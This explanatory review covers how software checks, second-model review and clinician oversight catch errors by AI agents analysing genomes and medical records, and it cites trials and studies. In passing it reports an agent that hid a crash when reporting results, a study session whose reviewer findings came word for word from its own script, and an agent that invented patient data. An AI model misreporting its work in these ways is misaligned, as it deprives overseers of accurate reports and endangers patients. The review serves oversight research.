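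Running the rules as code didn't raise accuracy further, but it made the result repeatable and confined any error to one step. Reference data helped the models most when they had to work out which version of a gene a person had. Given only the variants, the strongest model named a version for 93.4% of inputs but was right on only 39.6%. Given the table that defines each version as well, it was right on 96.7%, so it could evidently use the table but not reproduce it from memory.

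Corpas has promoted ready-made programs of this kind since early 2026, so an independent replication would be useful. He notes that clinical validation would need messier inputs and a comparison with people. A bug in a fixed program affects every patient in the same way, as the empty-file error could have done, so Corpas and colleagues want each program to have a version number and its own tests.

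### Genomi

Genomi is an open-source harness that combines several of these ideas for people who want an agent to examine their own DNA. It reads a variant file or a consumer DNA export into a database on the user's computer, which an agent such as Claude Code or Codex can query. According to Product Hunt's *Genomi*, the harness offers 88 tools that draw on 30 databases, including ClinVar and gnomAD.

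Genomi's introduction lists questions an agent should answer about a particular person, including whether the test measured the variant, whether software could make a call in that region, which genome build the file uses, and whether the evidence is clinical or preliminary. Genomi also keeps a journal of each investigation. These are sensible choices, and several correspond to mistakes Bloom's agents made.

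But providing a tool doesn't ensure that the agent uses it. One of Genomi's makers, posting as matthewzmd in *Show HN*, writes that the agent calls the tools "as it sees fit." The agent could therefore skip the callability check, unless Genomi makes it compulsory elsewhere.

Keeping the raw file at home also protects privacy only partly if the agent runs on a company's servers, because the rows it retrieves go there, and those rows are likely to be the most revealing. SourcePulse's *genomi* describes the software as experimental and not a diagnostic device, and makes users responsible for the privacy of its output. The makers' accounts describe features but give no error rates. A fair test would give one model the same genomes with and without Genomi, including some files with the wrong build or an unmeasured gene.

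### A source for every claim

The software running the AI agent can reject any statement in the agent's draft findings that doesn't link to a variant, a clinical note or a paper. In genome.computer's *The Genome*, a file format for use with Claude or Codex, each interpretation must cite the rule behind it and the date of the data. The design also calls for the agent to refuse questions outside its scope.

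Code can confirm that a cited paper exists and that a quoted number appears in it. Deciding whether the paper supports the claim takes a model or a person, and people get this wrong too. Song (2026) admits that the first version of *Cross-Context Review*, a study of AI reviewers, credited another paper with two figures that don't appear in it. Song found the mistake by checking every citation against its source.

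A harness can also filter out facts that the agent made up about the patient. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenManus, an open-source agent running on Meta's Llama-4, in 414 simulated consultations. The agent invented 1,516 patient answers or test results, and a filtering step that also used Llama-4 blocked 73% of them. A version that was given medical instructions and encouraged more to use tools invented 986, of which the filter blocked 83%.

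The abstract gives a higher figure, 89.9%, because it also credits the improved version with the inventions it never made. Even with that version, at least one invention got through in about a third of consultations. An invention counted as "blocked" if the agent did not present it to the patient as fact, so a blocked invention could still influence the agent's reasoning. Diagnoses were no less accurate in the affected consultations, which is reassuring but hard to explain.

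A correctly sourced number can still be wrong, as Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 public data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and compared its work with the published analysis. They ran the model three times with each combination of three modes (Chat, Code and the more independent Cowork) and three kinds of instructions. Of the 27 runs, 18 involved analyzing the data, and 17 of those finished.

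In nearly all the finished runs, the written results matched the log of the code's output. But in one run, faulty code reversed the direction of an effect. The agent reported that better initial vision was "paradoxically" linked to a shorter period of good vision, and confidently explained why. A check that compared the text with the log would not have caught this error.

### Steps the agent cannot skip

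The agent also left out routine statistical checks. The main statistical model in the eye study assumes that each factor, such as initial vision, has a constant effect over time. The agent did not test that assumption in any of the original runs, although the data violated it. The published analysis had the same weakness. When Wu, Fu and colleagues explicitly asked for diagnostic checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs.

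That is a large improvement from one instruction, but a harness can also enforce the step in code. The program that writes a genome report could run only once every variant on the short list has a recorded number of DNA fragments, a strand count and a quality flag. It could then hold back any variant with a warning, which would have stopped the SYN2 error.

FlowAgent, the harness used in *FlowBench*, requires the model to put each step of its plan after the steps it depends on. Cribbs found that the score for complete plans reached 100% with this rule and one extra search for missing steps, but fell to zero without the rule. Sending a faulty plan back to the model in the same conversation lowered completeness by 23.7 points.

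Required steps catch only the errors that their designers expected, and models follow prohibitions less reliably than required steps. In the eye study, the most detailed instructions told the agent to leave the number of injections out of a formula and explained why. Every run that adopted the recommended data structure included the number anyway. In four runs, an estimate that should have been about 1.43 came out between 1.22 and 1.26. Wu, Fu and colleagues recommend inspecting the formula, because a good written plan did not ensure correct code. A short program could check the formula against a list of forbidden variables.

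### Running the analysis again

Repeating an analysis helps when errors are random. Cribbs cites an Anthropic case study in which leading models retrieved the same viral dataset in three different ways on three identical runs. If each run has an independent 10% chance of error, at least two of three runs will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repetition also helped the Boston Children's team tell stable answers from unstable ones.

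Taking a majority vote across repeated runs is much less useful when the model makes the same mistake every time. When the agent in the eye study wrote its own plan, all six runs in Chat and Code mode counted 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of the correct 5,978. Each time, the code dropped 184 eyes because it used a strict inequality (such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to"). One of the three Cowork runs gave the same wrong number, so a vote among all nine runs would have chosen it by seven to two.

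The model had learned the correct number, 5,978, in training and gave it when Wu, Fu and colleagues asked about the study without supplying any files. But it never used that number to check its own count. Instructions that spelled out who belonged in the group fixed the problem in seven of the eight runs that finished.

A harness can catch more errors by changing something between runs. In an example from Corpas and colleagues, an agent runs two different variant-calling programs on the same DNA fragments. An error that only one program makes then shows up as a disagreement between their results. An error in the fragments themselves may still lead both programs to the same wrong result.

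### Why a second model is not a full second opinion

The harness can also ask another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, to look for faults in the finished analysis. Suppose that each model misses an error with probability p, and that the correlation between their misses is r. The chance that both miss it is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both models miss an error if their misses are independent. The second adds the misses that the models share, perhaps because they learned from similar text or received the same misleading summary. For p = 0.1, both models miss 1% of errors if r = 0 and 5.5% if r = 0.5. If r = 1, both miss the same 10%, so the second model catches no errors that the first missed.

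At r = 0.5, the second model misses 55% of the errors that the first model missed, even though it misses only 10% of errors overall. Models from different companies probably have a lower r than two copies of one model, which fits the harm study, where mixed teams did better. Nobody seems to have measured r for genome analysis.

A second model may catch errors in an analysis even with no new evidence, mainly because looking for faults is a different task from building an explanation. Some people doubt that such a review adds much, since a better model should have done the analysis in the first place and a worse one may talk the first model out of a right answer. However, after Bloom's agents connected about 100 genes in a persuasive story, a request for harsh criticism exposed the story's flaws without any new test.

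A fresh session may also help because models are poor at correcting their own work. Song cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when these appeared to come from someone else. Song's own experiment planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed them in four ways:

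| Type of review | Planted errors found | Complaints that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| New session with only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| New session that also had the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| One review in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Second review in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% |

Review in the new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review there. It still missed almost three-quarters of the errors. It found 40% of the critical errors and 48% of the factual ones, but only 19% of the important omissions. That last figure is discouraging because many of the severe errors in the harm study were omissions. None of the material was medical, and some complaints that matched no planted error may have been valid.

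By the formula, two such reviewers who each miss 73% of errors would still both miss 53% of them if their misses were independent, and 63% if r = 0.5.

A reviewing model can catch an error when the evidence against it is already in the files or in the model's training, such as when a common variant is presented as the cause of a rare disease. But it cannot detect that the patient's stepbrother had the collapsed lung if every note says the patient did. It therefore makes sense to give the model access to new evidence, such as the raw DNA fragments or the current ClinVar entry, or to let it rerun the code.

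### When to stop and what to leave alone

The harness could then withhold a diagnosis and give the clinician the reason if a required file is missing, the key gene has low callability, repeated runs give different answers or the reviewer's objection is unresolved. Developers can add confidence scores to these rules if they have tested the scores, as RadLE does for scans.

Such rules belong in code because a model's caution varies with the task. In *FlowBench*, every model correctly declined questions of interpretation that the evidence couldn't answer, but many of them tried to fix analyses that were beyond repair. Cribbs concludes that safe behavior involves two separate skills.

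No rule of this kind stops a wrong answer that is complete, consistent and confident. Adding more rules also stops more sound cases by mistake. If each of 20 rules independently stops 3% of sound cases, 46% of sound cases will be stopped at least once. Each stopped case then has to go to a person.

While it works, the agent can also be limited to reading the original files and writing drafts to a separate folder, without permission to order tests or edit the medical record. An unsafe repair would then damage only a copy, and a false statement could not enter the chart, where the next agent would find it. These limits do not make the draft itself correct. Fan and colleagues list boundaries on an agent's actions among the requirements for clinical use, but found that researchers measure safety less consistently than accuracy.

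Limits should also cover the choice of software. In one run of the eye study, the agent used Python instead of R and split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients by outcome, from 0.749 to 0.867. The wrong result looked better than the right one, and Wu, Fu and colleagues note that nobody could have detected the error from the output alone. A rule requiring R and a check on the number of rows would have caught it.

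### Versions and logs

OpenAI calls for versioned prompts and audit logs in future studies of rare disease. A useful log for a genome analysis would record the exact files, model, prompt, programs and database dates, along with the number of variants removed at each step. The log lets someone find where an error began, though it doesn't prevent errors by itself. If ClinVar later reclassifies a variant, the laboratory can also find every report that relied on the old classification.

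The harness should write the log, because a model's account of its own work may be incomplete. In one run of the eye study, the agent's script crashed. The agent fixed it, reran it and reported the new results without mentioning the crash.

Song's experiment had a more serious problem of this kind. The session running the experiment copied the reviewers' findings into result files and kept no raw output. Song later discovered that for one set of reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song could not confirm that those findings were genuine, so excluded them. The new session was then significantly better only than the second review in the original session, whereas including the findings would have made it significantly better than all three alternatives.

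### What the checks gain and what they cost

Tools and extra steps also take time and computing power. Liu, Carrero and colleagues compared Llama-4 alone with versions of OpenManus that ran on the same model and could search the web, run code and edit files. The table shows the most accurate OpenManus version on each test.

| Test | Llama-4 alone | OpenManus | Tokens per case, alone | Tokens per case, OpenManus |
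|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations based on exam questions | 51.4% | 60.3% | 14,576 | 168,957 |
| Consultations based on hospital records | 21.0% | 28.0% | 14,885 | 184,227 |
| Difficult multiple-choice questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 276 | 29,150 |
| Biology and medicine questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* | 5.0% | 8.6% | 1,061 | 14,837 |

Only the gain on multiple-choice questions was statistically significant. On those questions, GPT-4.1 scored 28.8% without tools and used 274 tokens, so choosing a better model achieved nearly as much as adding an agent. On the first test, the agent took 69 seconds, about twice as long as Llama-4's 32 seconds.

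These results probably understate what tools contribute to a whole-record analysis. The questions already contained the facts or let the model ask for them, whereas a model without tools can't open a genome file at all. The models are also old by late 2026. The extra cost seems acceptable for an analysis that would otherwise take a specialist days, provided the checks work, but the evidence for that varies:

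| Check | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|
| Tables and rules in place of memory | Measured: correct gene versions rose from 39.6% to 96.7% |
| Required steps | Measured: statistical checks went from none of the original runs to 17 of 18 |
| Filter for invented facts | Measured in simulations: blocked 73% to 85%, depending on the version and test |
| Review in a new session | Measured outside medicine: better than a second review in the same session, not clearly better than one |
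| Repeated runs | Mixed: can reveal unstable answers, but identical errors survive |
| File checks outside the model | Shown to work on one known fault, with no measured effect on error rates |
| Source links, rules for stopping, limits on changes, logs | Mostly proposed, with little direct measurement |

The measured benefits come from separate studies with different models, and none tested a complete harness on patients' genomes, scans and notes. Some of the simpler checks, such as rejecting an empty file, hardly need a trial. It is harder to predict how many errors would get past all the checks together, or how many correct findings they would block.

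Researchers could test these checks by planting faults in solved cases. They could swap two samples, change the genome build, delete the data for the gene that causes the disease, add a sequencing error to another gene and insert a relative's illness into the notes. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) ran similar tests with corrupted inputs and misleading extra files, and found that agents often complete an analysis reliably under normal conditions but do less well in these tests. Running each altered case with one check switched off at a time would show which checks prevent errors and which only add work.

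## What clinicians still have to do and how well they catch errors

Clinicians receive every finding that passes the software checks and every case the checks stop. Wu and colleagues note in the harm study that developers expect physicians to review each output and take responsibility for it. In experiments, reviewers often accept a model's wrong answers and reject its right ones. Accepting wrong answers may become more common as models improve.

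### The work that still needs a person

Someone has to decide what the agent should look for. In the invented case of the woman with lung cysts, "Why am I coughing?" and "Have I inherited anything serious?" would lead to different searches of the same files. An agent can suggest better questions, but the record may not show what worries her. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that what clinicians tell a model can improve or worsen its recommendations, so a careless hint about the expected diagnosis could mislead the agent before the analysis starts.

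An agent that reads files can't press on an abdomen or test leg strength. For this woman, one of the easiest checks is to look at her face for the small bumps that Birt-Hogg-Dubé syndrome often causes. Photographs can replace part of an examination, but someone has to know what to photograph.

Some facts were never recorded, or were recorded incorrectly. Unless the agent's software lets it question patients, a clinician has to ask the woman whether she was the one who had the collapsed lung.

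A person may also have to redirect an agent that has settled on an explanation too early. Bloom did this by asking for harsh criticism, and a second model can do part of the job. But the doubt often comes from something that isn't in the files, such as a doctor's memory that this patient's last two "relapses" were caused by missed tablets.

Choosing a confirmatory test is probably the task that agents are closest to taking over, since MAI-DxO already does it well in simulations. In a real clinic, the choice also depends on whether the patient can lie still in a scanner and how long the local laboratory takes. To confirm a genetic finding, the clinician should usually ask for a new sample, because retesting the old one would repeat any sample mix-up.

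If the laboratory confirms the variant, the woman has to decide whether to have regular kidney scans and whether to tell her relatives. A model may explain the options better than a hurried doctor, but more data won't determine which she should prefer.

Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. Payment, regulation and liability are all designed around a supervising human, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Institutions can change these arrangements, so they are a weaker barrier than AI's inability to do physical tasks. A doctor's signature protects the patient only if the doctor had a realistic chance of finding any error.

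### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. It can grow as a system becomes more reliable, because checking so rarely finds an error. If a geneticist reviews ten reports a week and one in five contains a serious error, she sees about two errors a week and keeps checking. If the rate falls to one in 200, she waits 20 weeks on average for the next one, and taking shortcuts seems harmless in the meantime.

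A more reliable system can still be safer overall:

errors that reach the patient = error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

If a system makes errors in 20% of its reports and the reviewer misses a fifth of them, 4% of reports reach the patient with an error. If the system's error rate falls to 2% but the reviewer now misses four-fifths of the errors, the figure drops to 1.6%, even though the reviewer catches a much smaller share. But if the error rate had started at 5%, only 1% of reports would have reached the patient with an error under the more careful review, and the same change would have raised that to 1.6%.

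Two experiments cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) provide some direct evidence for this effect. In one, by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In the other, radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

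Training doesn't seem to remove physicians' tendency to follow wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors.

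If both groups did equally well on the three clean cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 23 points on each of the others. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It may also understate the danger in practice, because people are more likely to become suspicious of a tool that is wrong half the time.

### Radiologists and persuasive explanations

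In a study published in *Radiology* on August 11, 2026, Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues examined what makes reviewers accept or reject a model's advice. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases from X-ray, CT, MRI or PET. GPT-5 was 76% accurate when given clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images. GPT-4o, given the clinical details and the images themselves, was 27% accurate. AuntMinnie attributes the difference to the expert descriptions, but the model changed too, so the study doesn't separate the two effects.

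| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Good use of the model's advice | 3.82 |
| Higher reader expertise | Good use of the model's advice | 2.06 |
| Better-written rationale | Rejecting a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better-written rationale | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| Higher reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| Higher reader confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

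The third and fourth rows show that a better rationale has opposing effects. If readers accept 30% of wrong suggestions and reject 30% of correct ones, these odds ratios imply that a better rationale raises the first figure to about 42% and lowers the second to about 25%. Readers' error rate therefore rises by 12 points when the model is wrong and falls by 5 when it is right, so a better rationale reduces errors overall only if the model is right more than about 72% of the time. GPT-5 was just above that threshold and GPT-4o far below it. The threshold would change with different starting figures, but good writing clearly has drawbacks as well as benefits in a model that is often wrong.

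The model's rationale misled readers in one case and helped them in another. A 50-year-old woman had a chest wall mass that was a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura. The model suggested synovial sarcoma with a rationale rated 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted that diagnosis. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one after reading the model's excellent rationale.

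The high odds ratio for model confidence needs careful interpretation. The Decoder reports that several leading models in RadLE 2.0 gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, so a reader who has learned to trust one model's confidence could be badly misled by another's. Model confidence also had a weaker effect among the more expert readers in Song's study.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a correct AI answer. In a brain MRI study covered by AuntMinnie, GPT-4.1 correctly suggested a rare tumor from a neuroradiologist's description of the images, but this helped neither of the two readers.

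### Do doctors make a strong system worse?

If a model is more accurate than its reviewers, their corrections may do more harm than good. In a 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone is likely to outperform physicians, with or without AI, at mental tasks such as taking a history, diagnosing and choosing tests. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

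Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies in which AI performed strongly. In one, o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists, tested on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%. In another, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. These studies didn't test what happens when a doctor can overrule the system.

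The main evidence on that point is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams improved on the better performer when that was the human, but did worse when it was the AI. Emanuel and colleagues partly blame "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to override advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than their own judgment.

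Similar evidence comes from *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), which reanalyzed 8,723 judgments from two studies of doctors reading images of chest X-rays and possible melanomas. In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone, although two of the gains over clinicians alone were small enough to be chance. In the melanoma study, adding explanations left the clinicians further behind the AI. The score was based on stated probabilities, so it penalized doctors who were right but expressed their confidence poorly.

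In both chest X-ray designs, the readers' deficit was slightly smaller when they had the patient's history. The difference is within the margin of error, but it points to the main weakness in the argument. A doctor who has only the same information as the model has little to add, but one who has examined the patient, or knows that a note is wrong, may have good grounds to overrule a model that is more accurate on average.

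In a recent trial, Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalist physicians write plans for six cases each. They wrote two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI improved the plans, but the AI-assisted plans still scored below those of leading models alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both what they wrote and what GPT-5.4 gave them. The physicians therefore contributed something the model had missed, but they lost more by ignoring its suggestions.

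In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it.

A Kenyan trial measured what happened to real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without GPT-4o checking their notes. The report covers 9,691 patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged about 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered 71.6% of their responses unjustified.

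These findings seem to support Emanuel and colleagues strongly, except on patient outcomes. The AI group wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed in 2.2% of its patients and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Most patients recovered either way, so there was little room for better advice to show an effect.

Sumant Ranji, a physician and one of the researchers on the harm study, uses this trial in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* to argue that doing better on measurable steps doesn't necessarily produce better care. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that patients with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His reply concerns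 what patients want and doesn't address the accuracy figures.

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of the four also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their case is strongest for narrow tasks with a clear answer, where the doctor and the model are given the same data. It is much weaker for a whole record with missing or false entries, and nobody seems to have tested it on such records.

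### Loss of skill after regular use

A reviewer who relies on AI may also become worse at the task itself. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. The study measured how often a colonoscopy found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

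| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. All the doctors in the comparison started using AI at about the same time, and there was no group who never used it, so other changes that winter could explain some or all of the drop.

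Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. A change of habits, such as waiting for the software to mark a polyp, seems more plausible.

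The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common after 60. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear drop in detection, but they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers that an important gap because inspection time can strongly affect detection. Detection fell most at the two centers with the highest starting rates, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

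In contrast, the Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in detection during colonoscopies done without AI. It followed one center for three years and analyzed 4,712 patients, half of whom were examined without AI. This study was also observational, so neither is conclusive. A better test would randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI, then have all of them work without it.

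Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that some of the benefit in earlier colonoscopy trials might come from doctors doing worse when the AI is off. AI looks helpful in the last two rows of the table, but both rates are below the rate from before it was introduced. Zhou finds this explanation hard to support without knowing which doctors in those trials had already used AI. More recent randomized trials found no significant gain for experienced doctors, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study* and AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*.

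Geneticists who always start from an agent's short list could lose the habit of questioning the filters that produced it. A laboratory could check for this by having each reviewer analyze a few solved cases a month without the agent.

### Three ways to arrange the review

A clinician can write down an initial assessment before opening the agent's report. Penda Health's tool in Kenya follows this order. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the clinician makes an entry, then the software checks it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. No doctor can form a complete view of a genome before reading the report, but they can record the most likely diagnoses, the expected inheritance pattern and what finding would change the plan.

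There is little evidence that this order beats the alternatives, though it seems sensible. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Neither order reliably beat the AI alone. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that accuracy in rare disease improved both when specialists used the agent throughout and when they consulted it after making their own diagnosis. When specialists who had diagnosed first kept their own answer after consulting the agent, that answer was more often right than wrong.

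Listing the evidence behind a written first view also makes it easier for a doctor to spot evidence the AI has already used. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate if the human counts shared evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks the odds of a disease are 1 to 4, and a symptom multiplies them by 4, to even odds. The model has used the same symptom, plus a finding of its own that doubles the odds. The correct result is 2 to 1, or 67%. A doctor who treats the model's opinion as separate evidence multiplies by 4 again for the same symptom and reaches 8 to 1, or 89%.

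In the second design, the reviewer sees the evidence before the conclusion. For a variant, the reviewer sees the number of DNA fragments, the variant's frequency and the relevant passage from the notes before the proposed disease. The closest evidence comes from a study of explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with GPT-4's reasoning in different formats. Step-by-step explanations helped them avoid errors, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. But an explanation still comes from the model, and Song's results show how a persuasive one can mislead. The reviewer can check a fragment count or an image slice independently.

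The third design has two people judge the case separately, as at Boston Children's, where at least two team members reviewed each candidate. As with pairs of models, a second reader helps only if the two fail on different cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about clinicians and AI. Two people who read the same polished report will probably miss many of the same errors, so one of them could work from the files without seeing the agent's conclusion.

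### The hours it takes

All three designs need time that clinics may not have. To check a lead, someone has to reopen the sequence data, read the papers and perhaps call the family. If a genetics clinic runs an agent on ten unsolved cases a week, and each case yields four leads that take an hour each to check, the checking takes 40 hours a week.

| Review arrangement | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| One reviewer checks every lead | 40 |
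| Two reviewers check every lead separately | 80 |
| Ten-minute screen, then a full check of the best 30% | 17 |
| The same, with a second full check of the best 30% | 29 |

Checking the agent's output is a full-time job even with a single reviewer. At the Boston yield of 4.8%, the clinic would make about one diagnosis every two weeks, and each would take about 84 hours of checking. That may be well worth it for a family that has waited ten years, but the clinic still has to pay for the staff.

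If the clinic has only ten hours a week for review, it can either spend 15 minutes on each lead or let the backlog grow by 30 hours every week. Limiting reviews to 15 minutes makes automation bias more likely, because a rushed reviewer can rely on little except the agent's summary. A quick screen saves more time but can discard right answers. It might well have rejected HSPB8, the gene behind Kyra's muscle weakness, because her illness didn't quite fit the gene's known disorders.

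Wu and colleagues consider case-by-case review unsustainable at high volume and expect clinicians to move toward auditing the system instead. If a clinic thoroughly audits 50 random reports and finds no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 6%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, the clinic would need to check about 300 reports without finding a serious error.

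A clinic could also test its reviewers by planting known errors in copies of old reports, kept apart from patients' charts. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20, the clinic can estimate that they miss about 40% of such errors. Planting errors regularly would also give reviewers a reason to keep checking carefully.

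## Trials, permissions and legal rules before routine use

Audits and planted errors measure how well an agent and its reviewers perform once a clinic is using the agent. Before that, a hospital has to decide how much evidence it wants, and regulators decide whether to allow the agent's sale.

### Four stages of evidence

A hospital could ask for evidence in four stages, each of which can reveal problems that the earlier ones miss.

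| Stage | What happens | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Solved cases | The agent analyzes old records with known answers, mixed with records of people who had nothing seriously wrong | Share of correct findings, false alarms per healthy person |
| Silent running | The agent analyzes current patients, but their doctors don't see its reports | False leads per patient, unreadable files, agreement with the diagnosis doctors later confirm |
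| Prospective comparison | Some doctors receive the reports and others don't | Confirmed diagnoses, time, staff hours, harm |
| Monitoring | Staff check samples of reports in routine use | Serious errors per 100 reports, and any change in that rate |

The Boston Children's study covered the first stage and went further by searching unsolved cases, but it used stored data throughout. Live data are messier because a scan may arrive a day after the notes, or a laboratory may change its file format without notice. Silent running exposes the agent to these problems before it can mislead a doctor.

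Silent running also creates an ethical problem. If the agent reports a probable tumor that the patient's doctors have missed, someone has to decide whether to tell them. The hospital could have a clinician outside the patient's team check urgent findings within a day and pass on the convincing ones. That would slightly weaken the comparison, but withholding news of a real tumor would be much harder to defend. Silent running can't measure how doctors respond to the reports either.

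In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on a similar sequence in its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The sequence is modeled on a doctor's career: training, a license, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Fixed tests would come first, followed by "clinical confirmation", which could mean tests on real patients' stored data, silent running, tests with actors playing patients or a prospective study. The FDA has not said how many patients any of these would need and has asked for advice on this.

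### What the trials have found so far

The trials of 2025 and 2026 mostly tested tools that do one job within a visit, not agents that work through a whole record.

The Kenyan trial of GPT-4o included 9,691 patients but could not determine whether the model's advice helped them. The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the group without AI, but the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 were in the other. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one.

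Deaths and hospital stays matter more to patients, but the trial recorded only 33. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, so nearly all the expense of a larger trial would go on recruitment and follow-up. Keeping the groups separate was also difficult. A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool, and in future trials clinicians in that group could open a chatbot on their phones.

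*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of nearly the same tool, found fewer errors but no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports a small test of Google's AMIE with real patients. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it had only a text chat and no access to the patients' records. The study tested whether the approach was feasible and acceptable, not whether patients got better. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in China of a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care. That trial also covered only one step in care.

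### Two proposed trials

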